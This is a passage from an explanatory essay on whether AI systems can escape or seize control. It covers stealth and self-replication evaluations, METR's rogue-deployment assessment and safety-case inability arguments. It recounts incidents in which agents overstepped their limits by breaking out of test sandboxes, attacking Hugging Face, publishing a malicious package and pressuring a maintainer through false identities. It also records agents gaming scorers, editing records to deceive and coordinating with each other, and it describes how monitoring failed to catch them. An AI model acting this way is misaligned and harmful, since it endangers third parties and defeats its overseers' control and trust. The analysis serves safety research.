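Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers a model released about half a year later. An early version of it passed three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the stealth tests, of which Google used only four this time. It did better than Gemini 2.5 on some awareness tests but much worse at finding gaps in email monitoring, so there was little change overall.

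Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare cases, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. Google was thus relying on the model's lack of ability to make up for a bad disposition. The testers also found that the model was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage.

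Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the new model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model could solve consistently: those with limited output length, restricted context and required human approval. The best results in 2025 had been 1%, zero and 15%, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro at stealth and was inconsistent on the other awareness tests, so Google judged that the model remained below its alert threshold.

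The card gives no total for the awareness tests. Under the original rule, a 20% success rate counts as a pass, so an inconsistent model could pass many of them. Even if it passed all eleven, the stealth results alone could support the argument, since the rule fails only when a model reaches both limits. But the argument would then depend on one missing ability instead of two, and on a handful of tests with small human samples.

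In April 2026 Google made stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level" in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches that level when Google can't rule out that its abilities would let it significantly undermine human control. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model has reached the level. The objection seems fair, particularly now that two parts of the original test suite support different conclusions.

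Evidence from outside the suite also suggests that AI systems can no longer be counted on to lack situational awareness. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute described an experiment with an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Phuong's team had tested only whether a model could work out details of a simple simulated setup.

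By the autumn, AISI had disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). AISI had also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These results make it harder to assume that newer models can't sustain a harmful course of action. They don't show how either model would score on the stealth tests, and an agent can cause trouble without hiding it well.

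Under its own rule, the original inference therefore still holds for Gemini 3.1 Pro, mainly because of the model's stealth results. The rule covers only a tested model and its immediate successors, so the inference doesn't automatically extend to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Self-replication

An AI that can copy itself to machines outside its developer's control is much harder to shut down. RepliBench, AISI's benchmark for this ability, covers obtaining resources, getting a copy of the model's weights out, installing it on other machines and keeping it running there. One task, Recursive Replication, tests whether an agent can create copies of itself across a network of machines and whether a copy can then do the same.

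When AISI tested seven frontier models in 2025, none could do every part of self-replication. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models were generally good at obtaining computing power, including navigating cloud providers' websites, but they struggled to pass identity checks, install copies of themselves and keep their access for long.

A task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model has a skill at all, but nine failures could expose an AI that is trying to stay hidden, though they might matter very little if nobody is watching. The same score can mean quite different things depending on how quickly the AI's operators would notice a failed attempt.

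In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which includes results from that year's third quarter, AISI found that several of these abilities were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments. The results suggest that keeping a copy running was harder than finding somewhere to put it. An AI attempting a real escape would also face obstacles such as billing records, changing passwords and people investigating unusual activity. The results predate the models involved in AISI's later incident, so they are weak evidence of how close the strongest current systems are to being able to escape.

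### METR's assessment inside the companies

METR looked for the same abilities in a more realistic setting. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored the models.

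METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed given the company's safeguards). These roughly match ability, goals and access, except that METR looks at a whole company rather than one model at a time. A weaker model might do more damage at a company that gives its agents broad permissions than a stronger model would at a company that restricts them.

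The agents can clearly complete some long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents have to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and current agents can do this for programs that would take a person weeks. The agents were also strong at finding security flaws.

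The models were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the effective strategies from the ineffective ones. The models only had to recognise a good strategy, which is presumably easier than coming up with one.

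When the agents tried to act covertly, they made mistakes that a competent person would probably have avoided. Some disguised suspicious commands in ways that made the commands stand out more, and others gave justifications that didn't hold together. Some drew the monitor's attention by checking on their own sabotage. METR's explanation is that agents do best when they can try something, see at once whether it worked, and improve on it. Trying to stay hidden gives them little useful feedback until somebody catches them.

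Making money appears difficult for similar reasons. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also covers AI risk, describes a trial in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in four runs. In another experiment, an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes also forced the shop to close for three days. However, an agent already inside an AI company may not need to earn money, because the employee it works for may have access to a lot of computing power.

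METR concluded that internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could take roughly as much computing power as was available to the person they were working for, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight. But they could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Either would have required them to keep logs, billing records and their own accounts of events consistent for weeks, and one mistake could have exposed them.

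This is consistent with the results of the stealth tests, because Phuong and colleagues tested whether a model could cause severe harm, and a small deployment that lasts until somebody investigates might not cause severe harm. But a small deployment is still a rogue option in Carlsmith's sense. If agents could start one and did not, the reason must be something other than inability.

The evidence on motive is mixed. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to complete it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent might still start a rogue deployment just to get more computing power for its assigned work. Operators could rely on the agent's limited abilities to keep such a deployment from becoming very robust, but not to prevent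 it from starting.

The assessment has limits. METR let companies redact details, and each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It says it stands by its conclusions, and it had unusually good access. A bigger problem is that the finding describes the agents of early 2026 and may already be too reassuring, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

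### Keeping abilities missing on purpose

The weaknesses that METR found are mostly accidents of training, and nobody designed them as safeguards. Developers can train a model effectively on tasks with answers that are easy to check, but success at strategy or stealth is not easy to check. Fixing these weaknesses would make the models more useful, and according to 80,000 Hours, the companies are working hard to improve their models' high-level planning.

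In the 2021 report, Carlsmith considers deliberately building specialised systems. A system that is very good at one kind of work and poor at most others has fewer ways to gain power than a generally capable one. It may be able to design a medicine but not deceive its operators, break into a server or manage money. Developers might still get much of the benefit of general AI by having several such systems work on different parts of a problem, with people or simpler software passing the results between them.

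Carlsmith doubts that developers will be content with specialized systems. Some jobs, such as running a company, draw on many skills at once, and a system with broad abilities can adapt when the job changes. Training one broad model and adapting it to many uses may also be cheaper than building a separate system for each. The success of general-purpose language models since 2021 has made these points more persuasive. A company that insisted on specialized systems might work more slowly or have higher costs than its competitors.

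Specialisation also helps only if the speciality itself is safe. A system that excels at finding security flaws and knows little else could still be dangerous, because breaking into computers can give it access to many other resources. A system that specialised in AI research might be able to build whatever abilities it lacked. Several specialised systems working together could have every ability on the list even if no single one did, especially if the software connecting them did the planning. Developers would then need to test the combined system, since each part could seem safe when tested separately.

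A general model given a narrow job keeps its other abilities. One that answers billing questions all day can still write code and plan, even if nobody asks it to. Narrow training can also have broad effects. Models trained on bad medical advice, for example, gave malicious answers about other subjects. If the billing model is safe because it can only send replies to customers, its safety depends on limited access rather than limited ability, and its operators need to know how well that restriction will hold.

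## Restricted access and harmless placements as sources of safety

If the billing model can only send replies to customers, its operators have limited its options. Operators who rely on incentives instead leave an option open and try to make it unattractive. Carlsmith gives two simple examples of limited options: a computer without internet access, which rules out some kinds of hacking, and a factory robot that can't reach the outside world.

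### How a job can keep an AI from power

A model without a network connection can't carry out any plan that depends on access to other people's computers, such as renting a server or copying itself to one. It can still influence the people who read its output.

Narrow permissions leave the model connected to the network but limit what it can do there. The billing model might be allowed to look up the current customer's invoices and issue refunds of up to $50, while the database rejects all its other requests. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. How well it protects people depends on how well someone has set the permissions, and people tend to set them broadly when a refused request would interrupt the work.

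Short tasks limit how much time an AI has to carry out a plan. If the operators wipe the model's memory after each ten-minute conversation, it can't carry out a three-week plan unless it can speed the plan up or preserve it past the wipe. A faster AI can do more in ten minutes, and the wipe fails if the model can leave notes. In May 2026, agents in training at OpenAI began writing files to a shared software service. OpenAI later found rare cases in training in which agents had left notes in shared systems, often as a kind of external memory. Other agents that found the notes sometimes inferred that they were not the only agents there.

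Some jobs are harmless without any restriction because they give the model nothing it could use to gain power. A model that sorts moth photographs for a museum, for example, doesn't handle bank accounts or maintain software. This kind of safety is probably the most convenient for operators, who don't have to keep anything locked. It is also the easiest to lose by accident, since operators may not notice that the model can reach something unrelated to its job, such as the museum's shared password file.

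Carlsmith notes that people can be more confident an AI will behave well if they place it in conditions like those in which they have already seen it behave well. But a close match is hard to arrange, because the world changes, partly through the AI's own actions, and moving from testing to real work usually gives the AI more influence. A sophisticated system might notice that difference and act on it.

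### Bostrom's boxes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described four ways to control what a very capable AI can do, rather than what it wants. Boxing restricts its contact with the world. Incentive methods give it reasons to cooperate. Stunting makes it weaker, for example by running it on slow hardware or withholding information from it. Tripwires automatically shut the system down if they detect signs of dangerous activity.

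Boxing can be physical or informational. A physical box might be a sealed room with no network and a metal mesh around the computer to block any radio signals the AI could send by manipulating its own circuits. An informational box restricts what passes through the remaining channels, perhaps to short answers that a human gatekeeper reads first. The gatekeeper is then the weak point, because a very persuasive AI might convince them to let it out.

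Bostrom regarded such methods as temporary and auxiliary. An AI that affects nothing is useless, and any channel that lets it do useful work might also let it gain influence. This is a good argument about superintelligence, but it applies less to an ordinary model. A narrow channel may be enough to keep the billing model safe, even though it would fail against a system that can outwit any gatekeeper.

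### Barriers that depend on the AI's skill

The grid system with no link to the neighbouring utility can't take over the neighbour's power stations through the network, however good it becomes at hacking. If a password-protected link existed, the system would behave just as well for as long as it couldn't get past the password. Its safety would then depend on its lack of skill, so it would lack the capability rather than the opportunity to take over the stations, even though the engineers might describe it as having no access in both cases.

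A missing link keeps *p*, the AI's chance of success in the threshold described earlier, at zero for every plan that needs the link. A password only makes *p* low, and how low depends on the AI. Operators can tell which kind of barrier they have by asking whether a much more skilled system could get through.

| Barrier | What could defeat it |
|---|---|
| The machine has no network hardware | A person who connects it, or who carries its output elsewhere |
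| A random 128-bit password | Finding a copy, since guessing at a trillion tries a second would take over a billion billion years |
| Software that blocks outside connections | A flaw in the software, or a mistake in its settings |
| A person who approves each request | Persuasion, haste or fatigue |
| An instruction to stay offline | A decision to ignore it |

Few barriers hold no matter how skilled the AI is, and each of those blocks only certain routes. For example, no improvement in the AI's abilities will let it guess the password's 128 random bits, but a better hacker is more likely to find where an employee saved them. Even the missing network hardware won't stop an AI that can persuade someone to install it. The instruction in the last row works only through the AI's goals, so it doesn't limit the AI's options.

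Most restrictions on current AI agents are software, and the agents are becoming very good at working with software. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, Anthropic warned that the model's skill at software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. Carlsmith argued in 2021 that security and monitoring have to improve along with the systems they restrain. Developers may be able to use other AI systems to help. Carlsmith also thought the human record at high-security laboratories and nuclear facilities was far from comforting.

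### Affordances

Some risk assessments treat an AI's circumstances as a separate factor, called "affordances". The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal. An AI's affordances are the resources and opportunities in its surroundings, including tools, accounts, money and people who will act on its advice. The same model has different affordances in a chat window and in a company's code repository, so assessing the model alone isn't enough to determine how dangerous it is. METR uses the same idea when it divides its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

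The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, also keeps the factors apart. Its chapter on safety and security groups the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities, and a third list that combines affordances with other sources. The third list includes a model's access to tools, computing power and physical systems, as well as the way a company releases the model and the level of human oversight. This list is broader than opportunity in the sense used here, and the Code leaves unclear exactly which items on it count as affordances.

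The separate heading is useful mainly because it forces a company to write down what its model can reach. That record may be wrong, because the model's actual affordances include any access it can get for itself and any that somebody has given it by mistake. In the summer of 2026, three organisations found that a model's actual access could differ greatly from what had been written down.

### OpenAI: a barrier that agents broke

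In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection and got any software they needed from an internal package service. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It assumed that the sandboxes kept agents off the internet and apart from one another.

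Agents got through the barrier more than once. On 8 May an agent in training tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, relying partly on information they had left for each other. A monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed it, then fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. From 8 July agents were on the public internet again, through a separate flaw that nobody had known about.

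The agents had an opportunity all along but lacked the knowledge to use it. Anyone looking only at the failed attempt of 8 May might have concluded that they had no opportunity.

The agents then broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of the processes that serve its datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single process to that level of control in less than 13 hours.

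Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems, and a day later it found evidence that its agents were probably behind the attack. OpenAI therefore discovered the failure of the barrier it had built roughly a week after the intrusion began, and after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

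Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), an independent team, had access to the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The internal research model accounted for roughly 95% of these agents. Together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

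A barrier that one agent can't pass may therefore fail against many. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If each had a one in a thousand chance of getting through, you would expect ten of every 10,000 to succeed. Copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way, which lowers the chance that any of them gets out. But once they can communicate, a single success is enough for all of them. OpenAI recommends several independent controls, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all. The package service fit that advice poorly, because many agents shared the same credential for it and it sat on the boundary between them and the internet.

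### Anthropic: a barrier that was never there

Anthropic also had incidents, at least one of them months earlier, with a much simpler cause. An outside company had built several hacking exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out that, unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not need an unknown software flaw to get online.

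Anthropic's later assessment covers four incidents and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it reached | How it understood the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Said repeatedly that the internet was simulated |
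| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Thought it was on a copy of the entire internet, and stopped once it realised that it wasn't |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

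PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all fifteen systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them, so the harm was smaller than it might have been.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed any of this while it was happening. The company found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and reported them on 30 July. The search missed a group of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident, which dated from January, only in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. That seems right, and it is the strongest evidence here for restricted access, since the models would clearly use whatever connection they found.

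### The UK AI Security Institute: a door left open on purpose

UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools for hacking exercises on simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute did not foresee that an agent would use the connection to act against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable. AISI was therefore relying on the models' own restraint, and on an assumption about their abilities, to keep outsiders safe.

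The institute ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to pressure one of them. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and files it left behind. Wiping an agent's memory after each run would not have prevented that.

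On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour the team had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. The behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because no monitoring covered the evaluation itself.

None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from the institute's other systems, so it is hard to say how strong that barrier was. They already had internet access and may have had no reason to attack the sandbox.

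### A belief that the setting was simulated

The most charitable interpretation of these incidents is that the models thought nobody was getting hurt. Anthropic took this view in July, when it described its first three cases as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to have attacked real targets believing the targets were part of the exercise. A model that has been told it has no internet access might reasonably assume that a real website is simulated.

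Anthropic later withdrew that claim, most clearly for Mythos 5. It showed the outputs from that incident one at a time to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The model was able to tell that the system was real, but once it had committed to a plan, its reasoning favored the conclusion that the system was not real.

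The researchers also replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, but gave the model stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the sandbox stayed at roughly 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

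The model's stated belief therefore seems to have had little influence on the attack. If the belief had been the reason for the attack, weakening it should have made the attack less common. The model went ahead when the target might be real, and gave up its original route only when it was told outright that the target was real. It gave up that route every time it was told this, which suggests that it wasn't indifferent to real harm.

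The British investigators reached a similar conclusion from their own replications. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says that it is in a simulation.

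When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so evaluators cannot tell from such a test what these models would do on the real internet.

### Persistence at an assigned task

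Another interpretation is that the agents were doing the job they had been given and wouldn't stop. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed to work longer. Many of them apparently started looking for a way out because there was no legitimate way to finish.

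Anthropic's experiments show how quickly a model working on a task can start to disregard a limit. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that it could only interact with the systems named in its task. It stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Impossible tasks don't explain all of the overstepping. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Mere persistence is an even weaker explanation for the OpenAI agents' behavior. Wijk and colleagues found that some of them ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, in order to learn something useful to the group. An agent that cared only about finishing its task would have little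 reason to do that. OpenAI suggests that the agents' cooperation came from training that rewarded working with other agents.

### Foreign goals

An AI's foreign goal can be modest. OpenAI wanted its agents to exploit particular flaws so that it could measure their skill, but many agents tried to get a passing score by other means, which their operators did not want. OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues, who also investigated, think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer.

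OpenAI also found a plausible origin for this goal. In training, agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and both habits became more common over training runs that contributed to the internal model. Most of the agents in the attack probably didn't misunderstand their task, since the instructions made clear which flaw each was supposed to exploit, and Wijk and colleagues report that the agents knew the attack was out of scope and unethical.

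If that is correct, the OpenAI agents fit Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking on a small scale. They gained credentials and control over computers in ways nobody intended, and did so because of what they were trying to achieve. But there is little sign that they wanted power for anything beyond the evaluation. When they tampered with records of their own actions, their written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, and they did not appear to be hiding from people. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents. The independent investigation did not examine whether the OpenAI agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

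The same explanation may not fit every model. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew to be real, but became much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might well have been enough to stop it. They would probably have had less effect on the OpenAI agents, which were already ignoring clear instructions. Anthropic's internal research model stopped on its own when it understood where it was, but it kept attacking in most replays from its transcript.

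Having no internet connection would have protected outsiders whichever explanation was right. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) therefore says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Monitoring depends more on the AI's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them, too, to treat the internet as simulated.

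## How a safety case argues that a model is unable to cause harm

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to convince other people that it won't cause a disaster. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) outlines what one might look like for advanced AI. The developer describes the system and where it will run, lists the outcomes that must not happen, and argues that they are unlikely enough over a fixed period. The limit might be a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

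### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues ask how someone might argue that a robber will not steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, and a control argument is that the robber is in jail. In AI, control means using measures such as monitoring and isolation to stop a model from doing harm it could otherwise do. A trustworthiness argument is that the robber is not the kind of person who steals. In a deference argument, the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety. The AI equivalent is an assurance from an AI adviser whose judgement is at least as reliable as a human expert's.

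An inability argument has to hold even if the developer published the model's weights and removed every restriction on it. The unskilled grid system described earlier might meet this standard. The skilled one with no link to the neighbouring utility would not, so its developer would need a control argument.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to argue first that their systems were unable to cause harm, and to turn to the other arguments as the systems became more powerful. In 2024 developers still relied mostly on the inability argument, often without stating it explicitly.

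### The inability argument step by step

A red team (people who act as attackers) first lists harmful strategies that a user or the AI itself could follow. It then designs proxy tasks that any model able to carry out those strategies could also do. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that this ability will stay too low to carry out the strategies while the model is in use.

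To list the strategies, the red team needs people who know how real attacks work. Clymer and colleagues consider one strategy in which an AI survives on the internet, earns money and copies itself until it has a lot of resources. The team could miss a strategy. UK AISI, for example, did not foresee that its agents would use their internet access against real people. Since no list can be complete, the developer must also defend a sixth claim, that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the attackers and AI systems it stands in for. The developer can support this claim by testing how well the model plans, because a model that plans badly is unlikely to think of something that a team of experts missed.

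Proxy tasks let the developer test for a dangerous ability without doing anything dangerous. To test whether a model could survive online, the developer might ask it to use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. The argument is that any AI able to carry out the whole plan could open an account, so a model that can't open one can't carry out the plan. The argument fails if the model could get a person to open the account instead. The best remedy is to choose easy tasks that every version of the plan requires, or to test each alternative.

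Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one, because one success is enough to show the ability, but a model that fails once might succeed on another attempt. If a model fails a task in ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 50 failures the upper limit is about 6%, and after 300 it is about 1%. Even a 6% success rate could be enough to cause harm if the AI can keep trying without being noticed.

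A better prompt can also raise a model's score considerably. The red team therefore does the tasks itself, trains the model on records of its work, and tests the model again. This training is called supervised fine-tuning, and Clymer and colleagues call it the gold standard for inability arguments. They consider reinforcement learning weaker evidence because it rewards the model for its own successful attempts, and the model may never try the right approach.

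Fine-tuning can fail too. The examples may be too few or too similar, the training may go wrong for technical reasons, or a very advanced model might deliberately resist it. Fine-tuning could also make a model worse by steering it away from its best method, as Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. For example, a model that solves physics problems best by writing simulations might do worse after testers train it on exact mathematical solutions. Testers can reduce this risk by trying several kinds of training, but Clymer and colleagues admit that nobody understands very well when fine-tuning can be trusted to reveal a model's abilities.

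The last step is to argue that the model will remain unable to cause harm. A model that keeps learning after release might have hundreds of conversations with biology professors and learn missing steps in making a biological weapon. Somebody might also build better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A developer can keep testing the model and withdraw it if necessary, but only if nobody else has a copy of the weights. Otherwise the developer needs a margin of safety, which is a wide gap between the hardest version of a task that the model can do and the version that would be dangerous. GPT-2, an early language model, had a very wide margin. A developer can measure the gap by testing the model on easier versions of the task.

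### A cyber case from top to bottom

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote an inability argument for cyberattacks. They start with a claim about the whole system and break it down until each part is specific enough to test. They also list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

| Level | Claim | A possible defeater |
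|---|---|---|
| Whole system | The system poses no unacceptable risk | The developer has overlooked a major type of risk |
| Cyber risk | Neither familiar nor novel kinds of cyberattack pose an unacceptable risk | A novel attack does its harm before anyone can respond |
| Risk model | The system can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical national infrastructure | Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer doesn't know about them |
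| Proxy tasks | The system stays below set scores at finding and exploiting software flaws | The developer chose tasks that the system happens to be bad at |
| Test result | The system scored below the limit in each test | The testers did not bring out its full ability |

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a test system and find a hidden string of text. They are easy to score because the player either finds the string or doesn't. To set the limit, the developer needs to know how well people do without the AI.

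Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-experts using only internet search solve 10% of the challenges for finding flaws, and apprentices solve 40%, which the developer sets as the limit. Non-experts working with the model then solve 15%. The developer also tests the model as an agent, both alone and with occasional human help, because someone with a little technical skill could build such an agent. If all these scores are below 40%, and the same is true of the challenges for exploiting flaws, the results support the claim about proxy tasks. That claim supports the further claim that the model can't turn a non-expert into an apprentice, provided that the challenges are enough like real attacks and the volunteers enough like real attackers, though volunteers may not try as hard as a criminal would.

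Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the least sophisticated dangerous uses. If a model can't help with those, they think it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This seems plausible, but an expert might benefit a lot from an unreliable tool that would only confuse a beginner.

The template deals with people who misuse a model. For an AI with foreign goals, the attacker is the model, so a risk model might be that an agent breaks into its developer's servers without help. Comparisons between non-experts and apprentices would then matter less than the level of skill the break-in requires. The developer would also have to seriously consider whether the model failed the tests on purpose.

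### Unable to scheme, or unable to do harm by scheming

Balesni and colleagues distinguish two arguments that a model is unable to cause serious harm by scheming. A developer might argue that the model can't scheme. To scheme, a model has to realise that its overseers have different goals and can affect whether it achieves its own. It must then play along for the time being, evade or disempower the overseers, or try to change what they want. The developer might instead accept that the model can scheme but argue that it isn't skilled enough to do serious harm that way, even if nobody tries to stop it.

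A model could meet either condition without the other. A model that is excellent at hacking but doesn't know that anyone oversees it can't scheme, though it could do a lot of damage if somebody else directed it. A model that hides its goals well but is poor at hacking, sabotage and persuasion can scheme, but can't do much harm by scheming. Phuong and colleagues' stealth and awareness tests, described earlier, are a practical example of this kind of argument.

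Balesni and colleagues write the risk as a product of three probabilities:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes).

The model's goals mainly affect the middle term, the probability that the model schemes if it can. A developer who knows nothing about those goals can set this term to 1, its highest possible value, and still put an upper bound on the total risk. For example, if there is a 20% chance that the model can scheme and a 0.5% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it schemed, the total risk is at most 0.1%.

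The main attraction of an inability argument is that the developer can assume that the model has the worst possible goals and still conclude that it is safe. This matters because nobody has a reliable way to measure a model's goals, and Balesni and colleagues think that arguments about alignment are too immature to be the core of a safety case.

The terms are related, however, so the numbers must be estimated carefully. If the model turns out to be able to scheme, it is probably more capable in other ways than its developer thought, so the 0.5% has to be an estimate for that more capable model. Balesni and colleagues expect that any probabilities calculated with current methods would be badly off, and use the formula mainly to organise the reasoning.

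### Harm and failed attempts

An argument that doesn't address a model's goals can show that the model won't succeed in causing harm, but not that it won't try. The developer of the inept grid system described earlier, which keeps attacking its neighbour's login page, could truthfully argue that the system is unable to cause harm, even though it is seeking power. An argument that a model can't scheme also rules out covert attempts, but the model might still make open ones.

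In a safety case, harm means the outcomes that the developer listed at the start. If the list contains only catastrophes, the argument does not rule out smaller successful attacks. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have counted as a catastrophe under the example limits of Clymer and colleagues. A developer's safety case could therefore be sound even if its model broke into another company's systems.

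An inability argument may apply to only one setting. Balesni and colleagues give the example of an extremely persuasive model that only sorts text into categories and so has no way to use its persuasive skill. They warn that such arguments are harder to make for highly autonomous systems, which might obtain access they were not given.

### When a model fails on purpose

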